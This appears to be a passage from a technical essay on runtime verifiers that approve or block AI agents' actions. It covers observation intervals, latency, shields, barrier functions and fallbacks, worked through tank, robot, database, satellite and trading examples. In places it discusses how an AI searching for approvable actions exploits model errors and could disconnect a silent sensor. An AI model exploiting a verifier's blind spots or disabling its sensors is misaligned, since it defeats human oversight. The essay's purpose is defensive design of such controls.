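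Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An explicit prediction can fail a test, and people outside the project can examine it, so moving the problem into a model is useful where the predictions are testable. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the model will pass those tests.

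They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the verifier needs a model good enough for every action it approves, not just for one plan, as the AI does. The AI's model might also exist only in a neural network that nobody can audit.

### How far the replies succeed

The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose allow for uncertainty, so they don't need the exact initial conditions that Dickson demands. But the stated uncertainty has to be right for the actions the AI selects. Suppose designers test ordinary actions and find that the model is wrong once in 1,000 steps. Their formula then gives a 0.99 probability of safety over ten steps. In the blind-spot example, where the AI chooses from 100 candidates at each step, the probability of avoiding the blind spot all ten times is only 0.37.

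**Sets of possible behaviour.** A proof that holds for everything people might do also covers their reactions to the AI. It doesn't use a risk estimate, so the AI's search for actions can't exploit errors in one. The approach works well if the set of behaviours is small enough to leave useful actions. A robot can allow for a person walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, because after one second the person must be within 2 metres of where they started. A purchasing agent can prove that it will stay within its budget however prices change. It can't prove that a large order will leave the market stable, because the set of possible reactions by traders includes a panic, and a proof that left out the panic would be unsound.

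Dalrymple and colleagues suggest runtime monitoring that disables the AI when observations contradict the model, with a trustworthy backup for systems such as cars that can't simply stop. This addresses Hatfield-Dodds's objection most directly, because it keeps testing whether the model matches the world. But it cannot detect a self-fulfilling forecast or warn of an accident that has no earlier signs.

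A stricter version approves an action only if the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. The proof then only has to cover a short time ahead, so the state estimate has less time to become inaccurate. This suits a car, which can usually keep enough distance to brake. But no backup can recall a private document after an agent has published it, so actions like that need their own proof or a person's approval.

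Some supporters of the framework accept that it suits well-understood systems that aren't dominated by chaos, such as power grids and some supply chains, and don't expect it to make a general chatbot safe. By that standard, even the atmosphere is a poor candidate because it is chaotic, despite its excellent equations and many observations. Restricting the domain is the most convincing reply to both objections, because designers can then list the variables, measure them and test the model. But it also gives up the framework's most ambitious use. Nobody has such a model of the domain in which an agent can send emails, hire people and spend money, and a verifier could cover only some of that agent's actions.

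## What observation rate and coverage would a verifier need between AI actions?

In a restricted domain, designers can work out how often a verifier has to observe each part of the world:

1. Take the tolerance from the safety specification.
2. Find the variables that it depends on.
3. Measure how fast errors in those variables grow, both while the AI is acting and while it isn't.
4. Set the observation interval from an upper bound on that growth, not an average.
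5. Subtract the latency.
6. Give each approval an expiry time.
7. Require a fresh observation before an irreversible action.
8. Choose a safe state to fall back to when data are late or an alarm sounds.

### From a specification to an interval

Suppose an AI runs a pump that fills a tank, and the specification forbids an overflow. The AI's plans always leave 300 litres of space in the tank, so the verifier can tolerate an error of up to 300 litres in its estimate of the level.

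The specification also depends on the outlet valve, because the tank could overflow if the valve were shut when the plan assumes it is open. The model therefore needs a variable for the valve's position and a sensor that reports it. Reading the level gauge more often would not replace that sensor.

Suppose the level estimate is wrong by at most 20 litres just after a gauge reading. An unmetered pipe then adds up to 20 litres a minute, and each run of the pump can deliver up to 20 litres more than planned. While the AI is idle, the error could reach 300 litres after 14 minutes. If the AI runs the pump once a minute, the error could reach 300 litres after 7 minutes. Designers who measured the drift only while the AI was idle would choose an interval between readings twice as long as the safe one.

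Using averages would be worse. If the pipe and the pump each add 5 litres a minute on average, the average error takes 28 minutes to reach 300 litres. Few real systems have a strict upper bound on error, so designers may have to use a high percentile of measured errors and count the chance of exceeding it as part of the risk. They also have to measure errors on actions the AI proposes, because an AI searching for actions that will be approved tends to pick ones whose risk the model underestimates.

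If a reading takes a minute to reach the verifier, the interval between readings has to fall from 7 minutes to 6. An approval's time limit has to run from the measurement, so an action that relies on a noon reading must start by 12:07, whether the verifier approved it at 12:01 or 12:06. If the AI can speed up, the approval should also expire after a set number of actions, because at ten pump runs a minute the error could reach 300 litres after 76 seconds.

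The verifier can observe different variables at different intervals. The gauge needs a reading every six minutes, but a valve that only the AI can move needs one mainly after a command to move it.

### A thousand actions

Where no strict bound exists, designers can work with the probability of a wrong approval. In another invented example, this probability is 0.00001 just after an observation and doubles with each further action. If the verifier observes the state before every nth action, the expected number of wrong approvals over N actions is about

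N × 0.00001 × (2ⁿ − 1)/n

The table gives the chance of no wrong approval in 1,000 actions. In the last column, every reading arrives three actions late, so each probability is eight times as high.

| State observed before | No latency | Latency of three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Every 3rd action | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Every 5th action | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Every 7th action | 0.83 | 0.23 |
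| Every 10th action | 0.36 | below 0.001 |

Observing before every fifth action instead of every action removes 80 per cent of the observations and lowers the chance of a clean run by only five percentage points. Observing before every tenth action removes another 10 per cent of the original observations but drastically lowers the chance of a clean run. The designers could then restore that chance to 0.99 only by making the initial probability about a hundred times smaller.

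The top row agrees with a theorem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025). If an agent may take only actions with a risk of at most λ, its total risk over n actions is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for 1,000 actions at 0.00001 each. The theorem assumes that the agent always knows its state exactly, starts in a safe state, and never runs out of permitted actions. A verifier with an ageing estimate doesn't know the state exactly, so its risk per action rises between observations.

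Sometimes the AI's own actions determine when the verifier observes the state, as when opening a file reveals its contents. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) studies systems in which each action has its own probability of revealing the full state. Until that happens, the only information available is the last observed state and the actions taken since. If every action in the example had a 50 per cent chance of revealing the state, the average gap would be two actions. The chance of a clean run would be about 0.92, compared with 0.985 for an observation before every second action, because occasional long gaps add most of the risk. A verifier that gets its observations this way should therefore also take its own reading whenever the gap reaches a set maximum.

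### Choosing when to take the next reading

For a system with many variables, the Kalman filter's equations can supply the interval. Enriquez Fernandez, Blasch and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sensor Fusion Through Covariance-Constrained Observation Decimation (CCOD)*, look for the largest number of steps d between readings that keeps every variance below a chosen limit. Their method treats d steps as one long step. If M moves the state forward one step and Q is the process noise, Mᵈ replaces M, and the noise becomes

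Q + MQMᵀ + … + Mᵈ⁻¹Q(Mᵈ⁻¹)ᵀ

The later terms are noise from earlier steps, which has had longer to grow. The software calculates the filter's long-run variances for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when one exceeds the limit.

In a test with 20 variables, half of them measured directly, a variance limit of 7.0 allowed one reading every 21 steps, and the largest variance just before a reading settled at 6.9995. In a simulation of tracking an object near the International Space Station, a limit equivalent to a typical error of 22 metres allowed a reading every 39 seconds instead of every second. The method applies only to linear systems whose rules don't change over time, and like the Kalman filter it depends on a correct Q.

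When errors grow faster in some states than in others, a fixed interval between readings must be short enough for the fastest growth. A **self-triggered** scheme instead uses each reading to calculate when the next one is due. Trimpe (2016), in *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation*, developed such a scheme for sensors that share a network, which can then give unused slots to other sensors. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) uses the idea to keep a controlled system safe between readings. For systems with several sensors, *Robust Self-Triggered Control Approaches Optimizing Sensors Utilization with Asynchronous Measurements* (2025) selects the sequence of readings with the longest average interval among those that keep the system stable.

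An approval's expiry time works as a self-trigger if the verifier recalculates it after each reading. If the plan keeps the 10,000-litre tank at most half full, the tolerance is 5,000 litres instead of 300, and the next reading can wait about two hours instead of seven minutes.

An **event-triggered** sensor measures all the time but sends a reading only when it differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. If the tank's gauge reports only differences above 50 litres, no report means the estimate is within 50 litres of the gauge. In an example from *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015), this method cut communication by about 80 per cent before errors rose significantly. At very low communication rates, however, periodic readings gave smaller errors. *A Framework for Distributed Estimation with Reduced Communication via Event-Based Strategies* (2022) simulates a system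 in which one variable's errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. At 72.5 per cent of full communication, the errors of its four estimators were 9 to 22 per cent higher.

Triggers do less well when many variables need measuring at once. In a simulation from *On the trade-off between event-based and periodic state estimation under bandwidth constraints* (2023), 15 systems sharing a network became noisier simultaneously. More of them then needed to send readings than the triggering scheme could handle, and a fixed rotation kept errors lower. During the geomagnetic storm of May 2024, many satellites likewise needed tracking updates at once.

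A worse weakness of event-triggering for a verifier is that a sensor sends nothing when its readings match the model, but also when it has failed or an AI has disconnected it, so the verifier can't tell these cases apart. The sensor would need to send a signed message at regular intervals to show that it still works, and the verifier would have to treat a missing message as late data. Event-triggering also reduces the number of messages but not the number of measurements, so it doesn't help where each measurement takes a lot of resources.

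### Acting on an uncertain estimate

A verifier doesn't always have to choose between approving an action and blocking it. A **safety filter** changes a proposed action as little as possible while keeping the system safe. A common type uses a **control barrier function** h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may therefore shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and at half that speed from 1 metre away.

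This guarantee fails if the position is wrong. If the estimate may be off by 0.4 metres, a robot that seems to be 2 metres from the wall may be only 1.6 metres away, so a filter that allows for the error limits its approach to 0.8 metres per second. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested such a filter in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, using a Segway and an error bound of 0.4 metres. The Segway drove at 1 metre per second towards a line it was not supposed to cross. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. The Segway stayed behind the line when it used the measurement-robust filter.

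Allowing for estimation error is harder when a robot has to steer around an obstacle. If the robot can't tell whether it is slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, there may be no single direction that is right for every position it could be in. A filter that requires one can make the robot hesitate in front of the obstacle. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) assume the worst possible position when they calculate how the safety margin would change without control input, but use the estimated position to choose the direction. They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter and then to be less cautious where less caution was enough.

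Each filter was tested on a simulated quadrotor in 1,000 runs. At the larger of the two error levels reported, the quadrotor broke a safety constraint in 17.7 per cent of runs with the standard filter and in 3.8 to 15.7 per cent with three earlier filters meant to tolerate errors. It broke none with either new filter. An earlier filter that checks every possible position was also safe in every run, but it failed to reach the goal in 2 per cent of runs and took 45 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.3 for the new filter without a neural network.

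On a real robot dog, the standard filter avoided collisions in seven of ten trials and the neural version in all ten. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. Nothing corrected its position estimate during a trial, so they made the error bound grow as it walked. The robot became more cautious as the estimate aged, instead of stopping at a fixed expiry time. But the neural version has no formal guarantee. A verifier would have to use the slower filter, which tests whether its calculated action is safe for every position within the error bound.

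When the sets of possible states and actions are finite, a **shield** can do a similar job by blocking any action that could lead to an unsafe state. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tracks every state the system could be in, without using probabilities. This can be too strict, because a state with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one.

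*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that tracks a range for each state's probability. In the paper's worked example, the probability of being in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 before a reading and between 0.54 and 0.87 after it. An action that is safe only in state 1 then passes if the shield requires a 50 per cent chance of safety, but not if it requires 60 per cent.

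The shield was tested on a simulated aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. Over 20 steps, the aircraft failed in 25.5 per cent of runs with this shield, compared with 35.5 per cent with a simpler shield that used a single probability for each state. But it got stuck, with every action blocked, in 21.5 per cent of runs, compared with 15.5 per cent with the simpler shield. Only about half of the runs ended well with either shield. A third shield, which ignores probabilities, blocked almost every action from the start.

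Results depended heavily on what the readings revealed. In a pole-balancing task with 82 states and 82 possible readings, nearly every run succeeded, whichever shield was used. In an obstacle course with 50 states and three possible readings, the new shield kept failures to 6 per cent, but 80 per cent of runs got stuck. Coverage may not explain the whole difference, since the tasks are different, but a shield can't supply information that the sensors don't provide.

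The formal guarantee is also weak over long runs. If each permitted action is safe with probability at least β, and a safe action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over H steps is (βγ)ᴴ. With β at 0.95 and γ at 1, this is 0.36 after 20 steps. To guarantee 99 per cent over 1,000 actions, a verifier would need a β of 0.99999, the same level as in the thousand-action example.

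### Irreversible actions and late data

An observation is worth much more just before an irreversible action than at other times. Suppose one in ten actions in the thousand-action example is irreversible, and the verifier observes the state once every ten actions. If each irreversible action comes last before the next observation, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.60. If each comes right after an observation, the chance is 0.999 with the same number of observations.

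Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, built a system around this difference. They call an action irreversible if the robot couldn't return to the earlier state using its reversible actions. A robot maintaining a lunar base takes reversible actions based on its records, even though the records may be wrong. Before an irreversible action, it takes the set of readings that uses the fewest resources while still showing whether every condition the action depends on holds.

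In 21,000 simulated trials with correct readings, the robot never took a hazardous action. Under a rule of always acting on assumptions, it did so in 7 per cent of trials. Checking added little time, as the median run lasted 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission. Checking the conditions of every action, reversible or not, took 1.50 times as long. The safety result depends on correct readings and on designers having listed every condition and recognised every irreversible action.

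The verifier also has to be able to get a reading in time. In one of the missions, removing a power module needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes, and Earth is about to set below the horizon. The robot must send its request at least five minutes before then or do without the module. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) proves a related limit on learning. Before a system commits itself, it can learn at most the number of readings times the information in each. A reading that checks one of many possible places for a fault provides at most one bit, however accurate the sensor. If the verifier can't take enough readings before the deadline, it has to block the action.

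When a reading is late, the verifier could take another reading, halt the system or alert a person. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest these options for an agent that has no permitted action left. An alarm needs a stronger response than a late reading because it may mean that the model's rules are wrong. Approvals should then stop until someone has found the cause.

An immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, according to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026). Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation and check that the system can still reach it. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows how to make this check when the state is uncertain. The method predicts the backup controller's path from the estimated state and requires a margin along that path for the estimation error, which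 guarantees that the true state stays safe. The verifier has to run the check while its data are still fresh, because it may need the fallback when new data stop arriving.

### An agent that edits a database

Suppose an agent merges duplicate customer accounts, and the specification forbids merging any account with an unpaid order. The verifier can read the relevant records exactly, so errors arise only if another program changes a record between the reading and the merge.

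That risk is easy to calculate. If a merge depends on 100 records, each of which changes once an hour on average, and the agent acts two seconds after the reading, the chance that at least one record has changed is

1 − exp(−100 × 2/3,600) = 5.4 per cent

Locking the records until the merge is complete prevents them from changing after the verifier reads them. Alternatively, the database can give each record a version number and reject the merge if any number has changed since the reading. The required rate is then one reading per action, and the required coverage is every record the rule mentions. If something goes wrong before the merge is final, the database can cancel it and restore the old values.

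The verifier can't calculate whether the records are true. For example, a customer may have placed an order by telephone that nobody has entered yet. It also can't calculate effects outside the database, so a change that makes another program send an email needs its own rule, and possibly its own sensors.

### A robot among people

For a robot that moves among people, the interval follows from distances and speeds. Suppose the specification requires a gap of 0.5 metres between a person and the robot whenever it is moving. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and can stop in half a second, over 0.25 metres. A person may walk towards it at up to 2 metres per second, and so may cover 1 metre while it brakes. If a camera locates someone 3 metres away, to within 0.1 metres, the distance to spare is

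3 − 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − 1 = 1.15 metres

The robot and the person approach each other at up to 3 metres per second, so the robot must start to brake within 0.38 seconds of the measurement unless a newer reading shows that it can continue. A latency of 0.1 seconds leaves 0.28 seconds between readings, or about four a second. If the person is 2 metres away, the robot has only 0.05 seconds, which is less than the latency. No reading rate would be enough at that distance, so the robot must already have slowed down.

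Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, used the same principle and walking speed to build shields for a simulated car. With a 1.5-second delay, a pedestrian could be 3 metres from the observed position. The shield braked earlier as the delay grew. The car never violated its safety specification, although rounding in the model sometimes left the shield without a permitted action. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a 1.5-second delay.

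These calculations cover only people the sensors can see. Someone may step out from behind a shelf, so the robot must assume that a person could appear at the edge of its view at any moment. The calculations also assume that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, which a running child would exceed. The verifier cannot calculate what a person intends, which matters if the robot's task is to hand over a cup or help someone stand up.

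### Approval of a satellite manoeuvre

Suppose an operator's AI asks to move a satellite into an orbit where it is predicted to pass 500 metres from another satellite. If the operator accepts a collision risk of at most one in 50 million, the collision formula used earlier gives a tolerance of about 100 metres for uncertainty in the satellites' relative position.

Public orbital elements can't meet this tolerance at any observation rate, because in Jankovic's Starlink data their typical error was already about a kilometre at the start. The verifier would need better data, such as positions from both satellites' navigation receivers. If these gave a relative error of 20 metres that grew by at most 10 metres an hour, it would stay within 100 metres for eight hours. If transmission and screening took two hours, the verifier would need new positions every six hours.

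A manoeuvre changes this interval. Suppose it raises the orbit by 1 kilometre and the engine's thrust is off by 2 per cent. The orbit's radius is then wrong by 20 metres, which puts the satellite 188 metres further from its predicted position with each revolution. The position error from this alone reaches 100 metres after about 50 minutes. The operator should therefore measure the new orbit soon after the engine stops, and approval for a second manoeuvre shouldn't rely on positions measured before the first. Every manoeuvre is irreversible because it uses fuel, even if the satellite can return to its old orbit.

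The verifier can't calculate what other operators will do unless they share their plans. It also can't predict a sudden rise in air drag during a geomagnetic storm, or detect debris too small to track. If data are late, keeping the satellite in its current orbit is a safe fallback only if that orbit is clear of close approaches.

### An agent that trades in a market

Some limits on a trading agent's spending and losses hold without any price forecast. If the agent offers to buy 1,000 shares for at most £10 each, it can't spend or lose more than £10,000 plus fees on them, however the price moves. To check this, the verifier needs only the agent's cash, holdings and open orders, which it can read before every trade. Selling borrowed shares has no such limit, because buying them back could cost any amount.

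Predicting the price is harder. Suppose typical price movements have a standard deviation of 1 per cent over a trading day of six and a half hours, and grow with the square root of time. If the tolerance is 0.1 per cent and designers want it to cover three standard deviations, a price is usable for

(0.1/3)² × 23,400 seconds = 26 seconds

This is not an upper bound, because prices can jump when news arrives and the verifier has no equivalent of a top walking speed to limit the jump. The agent can set its orders to expire so they don't stay open at an outdated price, but it generally can't reverse a completed trade.

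More observation also can't show the verifier how other traders will react to an order the agent hasn't placed yet, and past trades don't reliably bound their reaction to a large one. Cancelling all open orders is a sensible fallback, but the agent would still own whatever it has bought, which could keep losing value.

### A general-purpose verifier

There appears to be no published figure for how often a general-purpose verifier would need to observe the world, or how much of it, and a single figure wouldn't mean much because the required rate depends on the task. With the invented numbers above, the robot needs about four readings a second, the satellite operator needs one every six hours (or less than an hour apart after a manoeuvre), and the database needs one per action. No rate is enough for the trading agent's effect on the market. An agent with broad access might do all four jobs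 in one day, so its verifier would need a separate rate for each kind of action and each variable the action depends on.

The procedure also has to start from a specification and a list of variables. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that engineers can give strong assurance for a narrow guard such as automatic emergency braking, within limits like "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". But engineers don't know where people will use general-purpose AI systems, so they can't anticipate the specific hazards. Without a list of hazards, a verifier's designers can't set a tolerance or tell which variables to observe.

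A general-purpose verifier could still apply the procedure to one action at a time. If it can find a tolerance, a complete list of variables and an upper bound on the growth of their errors, it can calculate when the next reading is due. If any of these is missing, it has no basis for approving the action and should block it or refer it to a person. The verifier's usefulness would depend on how many of the agent's actions it could approve, which nobody seems to have measured either.
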